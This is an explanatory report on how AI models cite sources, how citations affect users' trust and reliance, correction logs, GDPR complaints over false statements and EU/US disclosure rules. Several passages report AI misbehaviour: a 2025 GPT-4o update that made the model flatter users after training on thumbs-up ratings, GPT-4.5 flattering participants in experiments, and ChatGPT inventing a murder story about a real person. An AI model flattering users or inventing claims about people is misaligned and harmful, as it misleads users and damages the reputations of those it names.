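Researchers use influence functions to estimate how much a single training document shaped a model's answer. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a project that applied them to questions about people's beliefs, emotions and everyday moral choices. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions too computationally demanding to run on trillions of tokens, so chatbots are unlikely to show these estimates beside their answers soon. Even with a perfect estimate, a user wouldn't know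 whether the influential document was correct.

Tracing also requires the training data, which few developers publish (European law requires only a summary). Users of most chatbots therefore have to rely on links to web pages.

### Measuring the quality of citations

Auditors can ask whether a cited document exists, whether it supports the sentence it follows, and how much of the answer has support at all. A program can answer the first question by opening the link. Someone has to read the document to answer the others, or have another model read it. The usual measures of support are

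$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}} \qquad \text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{factual sentences with full support}}{\text{all factual sentences}}$$

Suppose an answer contains ten factual sentences, eight of which have one citation each. Seven of the links open a real document, and five of those documents support the sentence. Then 88% of the cited documents exist, precision is 63% and recall is 50%. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, and the 88% would look best.

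Measures of citation quality don't measure accuracy, since a page that fully supports a sentence may itself be wrong and some true sentences have no citation. Even a wrong answer can come with real, relevant links. To prepare materials for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked Perplexity to explain why certain answers were correct, although half of them were wrong. It returned five to ten sources each time, all of which were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. An audit that checked only whether the links worked and were on topic would have passed all of them.

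### What audits have found

The 2025 European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC study described earlier found serious sourcing problems in 31% of AI assistants' answers about news. Broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the assistants common questions, such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The journalists who reviewed the answers didn't know which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

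The averages hide a large difference between products. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, which the EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. The average for all four assistants was 45%, so the other three averaged about 35% if each assistant gave a quarter of the answers. A user who knew only the overall average would have trusted Gemini's answers too much and the others' too little.

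Results had improved a little since a BBC study earlier that year, in which more than half the answers had significant problems. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still repeating the figures in July, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news. But the assistants have changed again since 2025, so the figures may overstate or understate the problems with the products of late 2026.

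Other audits have reached similar conclusions. Columbia University's Tow Center compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). Sohn, Hong and Park cite earlier work as finding that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support the answer they accompany (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*).

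*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) is the largest recent academic audit of what assistants have told people in real conversations. It analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections that run to 2025. In about 369,000 of them, the assistant had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had engaged with it. The researchers' software found wording that appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority in 31.9% of these answers, and a web address in 1.33%. Their check of a small sample suggested that the software had wrongly flagged about a third of the appeals to authority, which would still leave about 16 appeals for every web address.

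The records may exaggerate the gap because exported conversations can lose links that users originally saw. In the released records, 10.3% of Perplexity's answers contained wording that resembled a citation, and 39.8% of those had no link or source. Biswas and Lin can't tell how many of the missing sources were visible on screen. Their figures are better evidence of how often answers use citation-like wording. A model can easily write "according to experts" without giving readers a source they can open.

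These audits also check answers one citation or one problem at a time, so they can miss an answer that misleads as a whole. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Every sentence in such an answer might still have a supporting citation.

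### What citations do to trust

People often see AI answers they didn't ask for. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in seven countries, and about half of the health queries returned an AI answer above the ordinary results. They then showed 4,927 American adults answers of this kind on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

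Adding references raised trust, and it made no difference whether they were valid or invalid (invented or broken, for example). The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics: AI and jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. Colouring text by the model's confidence lowered trust, whether the colours marked only doubtful passages or confident ones as well. A developer who wanted users to trust its product would therefore have reason to add links even if they were invalid, and to leave out information about uncertainty even if it was accurate.

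Participants mistakenly counted broken links as support, but the experiment doesn't show that they trusted false answers. They saw the same text with valid and invalid references, so a broken link didn't indicate that the answer was wrong. Most of the topics were also policy questions without a single right answer, so nobody could calculate an AUC from the ratings.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Valid citations were the top results of a Google search for the finished answer. Random citations were links from other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about an unrelated topic.

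Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and trusted those answers less than the ones they didn't check. The cause of this correlation could run either way. Reading an irrelevant address could lower trust, but people who already doubt an answer may also be more likely to check it.

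Li and Aral found that bad references did not reduce trust compared with good ones, while Ding and colleagues found a small reduction. The results probably differ because Ding and colleagues used random links, which are easy to recognise. Their participants could see a link's address by pointing at it, and 42% of those who had citations checked at least one. After seeing one address unrelated to the question, a participant might have discounted the rest. An invented reference on the right subject looks plausible unless the reader opens it.

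### What citations do to reliance

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured how people rated AI answers and what they did with them. They gave 308 American adults two-choice questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Fewer than half of an earlier group had answered each question correctly. An AI answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column gives the AUC, calculated from these rates as before.

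| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 0.45 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.48 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.53 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.52 |

Without any help, people did worse than chance, because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. Explanations led people to follow more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, reducing both underreliance and overreliance, which few of the disclosures covered so far have done. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the reduction in overreliance.

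Explanations did help when they included facts that contradicted the answer. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People followed 70% of the wrong answers with contradictions like this, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so the comparison partly reflects differences between the questions.

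### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Li and Aral's results make citations look dangerous and Kim and colleagues' make them look useful, but much of the conflict disappears when only the ratings from each study are compared. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, too, people gave a wrong answer higher ratings when it had sources. On seven-point scales, their average rating of its justification was 3.90 with sources and 2.81 without, and their average confidence in their own final answer was 5.43 with sources and 4.92 without. Their final answers were also somewhat more accurate with sources, but an experimenter who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that sources cause misplaced trust.

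The quality of the sources also matters. Kim and colleagues used only real, relevant pages, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of finding the truth. Broken or random links would not have helped readers find it. Kim and colleagues suggest that such links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

The remaining difference depends on whether people open the links. This table, also from Kim and colleagues' data, combines answers with and without explanations.

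| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 73% | 20% | 0.46 |
| Sources offered, none opened | 75% | 24% | 0.50 |
| At least one source opened | 82% | 37% | 0.59 |

An unopened citation makes an answer look better supported, but readers remain about as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one. A citation can serve as evidence when readers open it. Comparing readers who opened citations with those who didn't probably overstates the benefit of opening them, since readers chose whether to click and the more careful ones might have done better anyway.

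Opening a source was also far from a cure. People who did so still followed 63% of the wrong answers. They may have opened a link that didn't address the question, or missed the relevant sentence in a long page. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share $d$ of them, checking is worthwhile when

$$d\,(1-p)\,L > c$$

If the effort of checking an answer is valued at 0.25 and the harm from accepting a wrong one at 4, a check that catches half the errors is worth making only when the user is less than 87.5% confident in the answer. A user who is 90% confident in every answer would be right not to check, even when given a link. Presenting the evidence better could therefore lead to more checking by making each check more likely to catch an error.

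### How often people check

Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Measurements of behaviour vary more, partly because researchers have counted different things.

| Source | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | inspecting a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
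| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | opening at least one link | 26% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, observed sessions | opening a link while thinking aloud | 64% |
| Reeves | saying that one clicks through to links | about 25% of users |
| Biswas and Lin | asking for evidence or disputing the answer | 29% of checkable answers |

The observed sessions had only 16 participants, and people explaining their thoughts to a researcher probably check more than they would at home. The figure from Biswas and Lin doesn't include clicks because the records don't contain them, so someone who opened a source and then carried on without mentioning it would count as having accepted the answer.

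These averages also combine people with very different habits. In Kim and colleagues' online experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. Biswas and Lin found a similar concentration. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. So only a minority of users treat the links as evidence.

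### Prompting people to check

Li and Aral found that people who saw an answer with references clicked more and spent longer on it than people who saw the same answer without them, so links prompt some checking. However, people with greater trust in the answers clicked more but spent less time on them, which suggests that people who click don't always check the answer carefully.

Hedged answers may prompt people to check sources more often. In a pilot by Sohn and colleagues, people opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers that didn't. After looking, they adopted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was irrelevant. Only six people took part, so the pilot justifies a larger experiment but little more. Its result fits the earlier finding that people did more web searches of their own after hedged medical answers.

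Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened sources slightly less often when the answer came with an explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation. Showing sources with an answer may not be enough. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, sourced statements changed ratings no more than a plain confidence label did.

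In real conversations, users were more likely to ask for evidence or object after an answer that contained a web address. Relative to simply accepting the answer, requests for evidence were about 1.7 times as common as after other answers, and objections were about 1.9 times as common. The links may not have caused these reactions, since users may have asked for links because they were already sceptical.

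### Making each check easier

A link to a long article leaves the user to find the relevant sentence. A developer could quote the passage beside the claim, or have a model explain what the article says. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options in a study of 162 American adults. Participants read claims, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, and judged whether each was correct. About 30% of the claims were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

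One group got the whole article, another got the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third got an explanation written by a model. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
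|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 86% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 19% | 16% |
| Explanation by a model | 25 seconds | 81% | 60% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. People who read explanations were fastest, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who read the article. Their overall accuracy held up only because most answers were right, so accepting nearly all of them worked fairly well. People who read the quoted paragraphs took over a quarter less time than people who read the whole article and caught about as many errors, but they rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out what they needed.

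The test put the explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. A model instructed to look for errors might have done better. Quoted paragraphs have limits too. For answers that summarised or listed several findings, participants were most accurate with the whole article, although the difference from quoted paragraphs wasn't statistically significant.

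If these rates held for the drug doses in the running example, quoted passages would help the user a good deal. Suppose she accepts the geography answers and reads a passage for each dose, adding 0.25 to her loss each time. The reading adds 12.5 in total, and she misses three or four errors and does about five unnecessary full searches for doses that were right. Her total loss is about 40, compared with 58 if she searches for every dose herself. If she read explanations instead, with the same loss per reading, she would miss about 11 errors and lose about 64, more than if she had ignored them and searched.

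Those gains depend on people reading the passages. Irons and colleagues excluded results for articles where participants hadn't opened enough of the material, so their experiment measures how well people check, but not how often.

### Showing support claim by claim

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits both an AI's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, matches them, and marks the answer's unsupported claims. It also lists claims in the papers that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't show. In the study, 26 researchers edited AI-written text, once with this display and once with ordinary citations.

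The researchers trusted the AI less with the detailed display, but they didn't edit its text more. They said they liked the idea, though many found the screen cluttered and were short of time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust isn't enough to change what people do when checking takes effort. Editing is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a person may leave a sentence alone after checking that it is right. Even so, the result gives developers reason to doubt that more detailed evidence will lead to more careful use.

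A simpler approach is to tell users when an answer has no source. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question. They had made one answer in each pair worse by giving the model poor source material or none. People chose which answer they trusted more, then chose again after reading notes on both. The notes were always truthful. Notes on the better answer might list the passages behind it, while notes on the worse one might state that it had no traceable origin or name a topic it had missed.

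People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw the notes and in 165 afterwards. Links between individual statements and their sources moved the most choices from the worse answer to the better one. The notes helped because they differed between good and bad answers, unlike a row of identical-looking links. However, the evidence comes from only 21 people, six of whom made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants also saw both answers side by side, whereas a chatbot user normally sees one. Some dismissed sources for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

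When an AI model shows no source, a user can ask for one. The conversations that Biswas and Lin studied contain many requests such as "Are you sure?" and "What is your source?" But the reply comes from the same model that made the claim. If the model was working from memory, it may repeat an error with more confidence or cite a source that doesn't exist. Asking helps only if it leads to a document the user can open and read.

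## Corrections, error histories and model updates

Many users never find out that an answer was wrong. They asked because they didn't know the answer, most of them don't open the links, and nothing they do later shows them the error. This also affects how much they rely on the model's next answer, because people seem to rely on a model less only after someone tells them about its mistakes.

### What people learn from a track record

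The best evidence comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, and could change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the third experiment, it argued for the right answer on all or none of the first four questions discussed. Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each question.

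The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. This time the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants it talked out of the right one.

| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Participants learned the right answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

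With feedback, people were much less likely to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

The 67% refers to people who began with the right answer and gave it up because a chatbot with a perfect record told them to, so it does not show people sensibly following a good adviser. Among people who talked to the reliable chatbot, those who had learned of its four successes accepted its one error more often than those who had learned nothing about its record. A track record describes the adviser as a whole, so it has the same weakness as an overall accuracy figure.

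The first experiment shows this more directly, because the chatbot was right on the fifth question for about half of the 123 participants. They all received feedback, and they had felt unsure about this question. They switched to the chatbot's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, which gives an AUC of 0.47. Feedback did change how often they switched overall, from 95% when the chatbot had got the first four questions right to 61% when it had got all four wrong.

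People without feedback did notice some differences in accuracy. In the second experiment, they rated the always-right chatbot as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one. In the third, over the first four questions, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But their doubts about particular claims didn't make them warier on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that the adviser itself is unreliable.

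Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of the people who disagreed with GPT-5 on the first question switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with human advisers. A good record could therefore raise trust only a little, much less than a bad record could lower it.

These chatbots had instructions to mislead, and participants earned nothing for being right. The feedback was also better than any developer could provide, because it came immediately, from a trusted source, about a question the participant had just answered. A public record of errors would arrive later and mostly concern other people's questions. No experiment has tested whether such a record would work as well.

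### Why a model is harder to correct than an article

If an article names the wrong mayor, an editor can change the name, and everyone who opens the article afterwards will see the right one. A model that answers from memory has no stored sentence to edit, because it computes the answer from billions of numbers that also produce its other answers.

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. *The Reversal Curse*, a 2023 paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. If a developer corrects a fact in the wording a user complained about, the model may still get it wrong when someone asks the question the other way round.

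Training that corrects one answer may spoil others, and an overall score can hide this. If an update corrects $f$ answers out of $N$ and breaks $b$, then

$$\text{new accuracy} = \text{old accuracy} + \frac{f - b}{N}$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. An update corrects 60 of the 200 wrong answers but makes 50 of the right ones wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. The developer can truthfully announce an improvement, but a user who confirmed an answer was right before the update has about a 6% chance of getting a wrong one if she asks again.

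### Updates and older accuracy figures

An accuracy figure applies to the version of the model the tester used. Software developers can often request a dated version, but someone using a chatbot usually sees only a product name, and the company can change the model behind it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. The task is narrow, but someone who read the March figure in July would have had no reason to doubt it.

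Even researchers have trouble keeping up with model updates. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues had finished their experiments, so they used GPT-5 for the last one. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When told to argue for a false answer, GPT-4.5 sometimes gave in and admitted the truth, which GPT-5 never did.

A test can change between model versions. Artificial Analysis replaced its questions between testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the later model's higher hallucination rate doesn't show that the update made the model guess more. A tester would have to put the same questions to both versions to find out.

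### What developers publish now

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that let users show the developer whether an answer pleased them, but users rarely learn whether the answer was wrong or whether anyone fixed it. Developers publish release notes about new features and broad improvements, and occasionally a report on something that went wrong.

OpenAI published two such accounts in 2025, after an update to GPT-4o on 25 April made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In the second account, OpenAI named a likely contributing cause, an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who used the buttons to report mistakes had therefore helped to teach the model to please them. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but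 OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good. The company promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported three technical faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One sent requests to servers set up for longer inputs and, in the worst hour, affected about 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another could insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The company's routine tests had missed the drop in quality. The model's published accuracy figures would not have applied to the affected answers, even though its name and training were the same.

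Both companies gave dates, causes and remedies, which is much of what a correction log should contain. But they described general behaviour and did not list false claims. No major developer appears to publish a dated log of individual factual errors.

Outside organisations keep records of AI incidents. For example, the OECD's incident monitor includes an entry titled *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), with an AI-written summary. These organisations can record that a model made a damaging false claim, but they can't see what the developer changed in response.

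### False statements about named people

European privacy law tests what developers can do when someone demands a correction. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. It also gives people the right to have false data about them corrected. The Austrian privacy group noyb has twice used these rules against OpenAI.

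The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a date of birth that ChatGPT got wrong. It did not name the person, but Fortune (2024) reported that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), OpenAI argued that it couldn't correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts, which left the false information in the system. OpenAI similarly warned in its privacy policy that it might be unable to correct an error "in every instance", according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company suggested that people in this position ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output altogether, which would prevent ChatGPT from giving either the wrong date or the right one.

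In the second, far more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the right number of sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) states that OpenAI sent him a standard reply. The complaint asks the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to give accurate results about him.

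By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a model that could search the web. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carried a report that ChatGPT had stopped repeating the false story about Holmen, and noyb attributed the change to the searches. Holmen and noyb still worried that the false information remained in the model. Someone could test this by switching off search and asking about him in many different ways. If the story came back, the update would have prevented it only when ChatGPT searched before answering.

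It isn't clear what deletion would mean here. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination is newly generated and doesn't reproduce an error in the training data, so OpenAI may have had no false sentence about Holmen to remove. Even true information is hard to find. In another case, described in the *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, OpenAI told a complainant that its training data had no index by person. It could search for something specific, such as an email address, but would not find every passage about the person. It found no match and offered to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training. The commission closed the case after hearing nothing more from the complainant. It made no ruling on accuracy because the dispute was about access to data.

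No European regulator appears to have decided whether false chatbot answers breach the duty of accuracy. In August 2026, noyb reported that Holmen's complaint was still pending and had moved to the Irish commission. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, had filed an earlier complaint that raised the right to correction. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over other matters, such as its legal basis for using personal data and its lack of age checks, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the decision had been Europe's only final one about ChatGPT's launch period. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court relied almost entirely on a procedural point.

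Regulators may first have to settle whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, and the story about Holmen read as fact. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which draws on five years of supervising AI, has sections on transparency, children and the right to object, but none on accuracy or correction.

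Holmen knew the story was false and could invoke a legal right. A user who gets a wrong drug dose has no comparable right under the GDPR, because a dose isn't personal data. Correcting ordinary factual errors therefore depends mostly on developers' choices.

### Newspapers, journals and Wikipedia

Newspapers have long published corrections, but they miss most of their errors. In 2007, the journalism researcher Scott Maier reported on a survey in which sources for stories in ten American dailies checked those stories for mistakes. They found factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the papers had corrected fewer than 2% of those stories. The length of a corrections column is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a paper makes.

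The problem for scientific journals is getting readers to notice retractions, even when those readers are professionals with good reason to check. Journals attach a notice to each paper they retract. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited papers after their retraction, and only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction.

Retractions also offer some evidence on whether admitting errors damages a source's reputation. Susan Feng Lu and colleagues found in 2013 that after a retraction, citations to the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers. There was no such fall when authors had reported the error themselves. In an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and others, however, news corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. A similar loss of trust would hurt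 a developer commercially, but it would benefit users who had trusted the model too much.

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, and Kittur, Suh and Chi (2008), in *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?*, tested how seeing a summary of that history affects readers' trust. They showed people eight articles with a display of who had written the text, how much it had changed and how often editors had undone each other's work. They manipulated the figures to suggest either a stable article last edited by an experienced contributor or an unstable one last edited by someone anonymous. With the display, 127 people gave 433 ratings on a seven-point scale of whether the article belonged in a trustworthy collection. Another 126 people rated the articles without it.

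Compared with showing the article alone, the favourable history raised ratings and the unfavourable one lowered them. Partial eta squared, calculated here from the published statistics, was about 0.17 for the display and about 0.06 for the article's real quality. The display moved ratings by similar amounts for good and poor articles.

So readers will act on an error history, at least when they look at it. Kittur and colleagues made sure people looked by asking them questions about the display before they rated the article. Because the histories were unrelated to quality, the experiment can't show whether a true history would help readers tell good articles from bad, but it does show that a misleading one could be very persuasive. *So you know you're getting the best possible information* (Pirolli, Wollny and Suh, 2009) reports a later experiment in which people explored editing histories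 with an interactive tool. This increased the credibility of both the articles and their authors, which suggests that openness can raise trust as well as lower it.

### A sample log entry

A useful correction log would have to deal with answers that vary with the wording of the question, fixes that damage other answers, and updates that bring an error back. The entry below is for an imaginary model and drug.

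| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| False claim | A child weighing 20 kg can take up to 800 mg of drug A a day. The correct limit is 400 mg. |
| Subject | Drug doses for children |
| Model version | Model X, version of 3 September 2026, without web search |
| Dates | Reported 14 October, confirmed 16 October, fixed 2 November |
| Fix | Further training on questions about doses by weight |
| Retest of this claim | 40 wordings: 31 wrong before the fix, 3 wrong after |
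| Retest of related claims | 200 other doses: 9 wrong answers corrected, 11 right answers broken |
| Last retested | 1 December 2026, on the current version |

The retests matter most. Without them, "fixed" might mean only that the model now answers the original question correctly. Here it still gives the wrong dose in 3 of 40 wordings, so a parent could still get it. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If a developer tries $n$ randomly chosen wordings and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about

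$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 7.5% for 40 wordings. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300.

In the second retest, the fix corrected 9 related answers and broke 11. That difference could easily be chance, but a developer that published only the corrected claim would hide the 11 broken answers. The last row is there because each new version needs its own retest.

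A log must also be written so that it doesn't spread the errors it records. Someone skimming the entry might remember the incorrect 800 mg figure, and a future model might learn it from the page. Entries on false stories about people should describe the claim without naming the person. Naming Holmen would repeat the accusation to readers who had never heard it.

### Reported errors are not a random sample

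An error enters the log only if somebody notices and reports it. For each subject, roughly,

$$\text{log entries} = \text{questions asked} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors reported}$$

Suppose users ask the model in the running example 50,000 questions about geography and 50,000 about drug doses. It gets 4% of the geography questions wrong (2,000 errors) and 36% of the dose questions wrong (18,000 errors). Users report 10% of the geography errors, because geography is easy to look up, but only 0.5% of the dose errors. The log then has 200 entries on geography and 90 on doses, so a reader who relied on those counts would trust the model less on geography, even though it is more accurate there.

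The same problem affects comparisons between developers. Suppose one company's model makes 20,000 errors, and the company searches hard and logs 10% of them. A rival searches less and logs 1% of its model's 40,000 errors. The better model then has 2,000 logged errors and the worse one has 400. Unless readers know how hard each company searched, a public log makes the company that searched less look better.

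An outside audit can correct for gaps in the models' error logs. Suppose auditors check 500 random answers from each of two models. They find 100 errors from the first model, 10 of which are already in its log, and 200 from the second, 2 of which are already in its log. The first log therefore covers about 10% of its model's errors and the second about 1%, though the second estimate is very rough because it is based on only two matches. The audit also measures the error rates directly, at 20% and 40%, so users can compare the models without counting log entries.

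The log adds detail about how a model fails. If many entries involve children's doses calculated by weight, users learn of a weakness that the average for drug doses would hide, and auditors know what to test next.

### Getting a correction to the people who need it

Few people will browse a log of past errors before asking a question. A developer could instead check new answers against confirmed errors it has not yet fixed, and show a notice on any answer that repeats one.

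Such notices would nearly always be right but would cover few errors. In the earlier example of 100 answers, acting on an error loses 4 and checking an answer loses 1. If two of the 18 wrong doses carried a notice, a user who would otherwise accept every answer would check those two, and her loss would fall from 80 to 74. But a more careful user, who already checks every dose, might assume that the other 48 are safe because they have no notice. If she stopped checking them, her loss would rise from 58 to 74. The notice would therefore need to make clear that most errors are not in the log.

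The parent who asked about drug A in September may need the correction most, but she won't ask again because she thinks she knows the answer. A developer that keeps her conversation could search for the false claim and send her a message with the right dose. This would mean searching private conversations, and it would miss people who had deleted theirs or used the model without an account. But it would tell her that the model had answered her own question wrongly, which is much closer to the feedback that changed people's behaviour in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

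## What the law requires developers to disclose

Developers publish almost all of their current information about how often their models are right voluntarily. Most of the disclosure that AI laws require concerns training data or whether a text was AI-generated, and much of it goes to regulators and business customers. The table lists the main European and American rules.

| Rule | Applies from | On accuracy | On the date of the data | Who receives it |
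|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, instructions for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Expected level and metrics | No cutoff date | Organisations using the system |
| EU, technical documentation of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test results, in detail only for the most capable models | Nothing | Regulators, on request |
| EU, information for companies building on a model | August 2025 | Limitations, but no figure | Nothing | Those companies |
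| EU, summary of training data | August 2025 | Nothing | Last month of collection | The public |
| EU, notices and labels for AI | August 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Users and readers |
| California, training-data law | January 2026 | Nothing | Period of collection | The public |
| US, federal purchasing memo | March 2026 | A duty to be truthful, but no figure | Nothing | Federal agencies |
| US, health-software rule | January 2025 | Measures of performance | No cutoff date | Clinicians and other users of the software |

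### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, comes closest to requiring accuracy figures. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and AI built into products that product-safety law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The developer of such a system must supply instructions that state the expected level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it (European Commission's *Article 13* has the full list). Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics.

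For the model in the running example, the clause about circumstances would matter more than the overall accuracy figure. The developer could declare that the model is right 80% of the time. But accuracy falls to 64% on drug doses, and the subject of a question is arguably a circumstance that affects accuracy. The Act doesn't settle whether it counts as one. It mentions separate performance figures only for particular groups of people, and only "when appropriate".

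Neither article sets a minimum score. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, explains in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) that general criteria are hard to write because the systems and their uses differ too much. For example, no single measure naturally suits both a program that marks exams and one that checks faces at a border.

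These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date. The amendment postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Even then, few people who ask a chatbot for facts will see the figures. The instructions go to the "deployer", which the Act defines as an organisation or professional using the system, not a private user. A hospital would learn how accurate its diagnostic software is, but neither article requires it to tell patients. A general chatbot also doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about medicines, although a tool sold for calculating doses might count as a medical device.

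### What developers tell regulators and other companies

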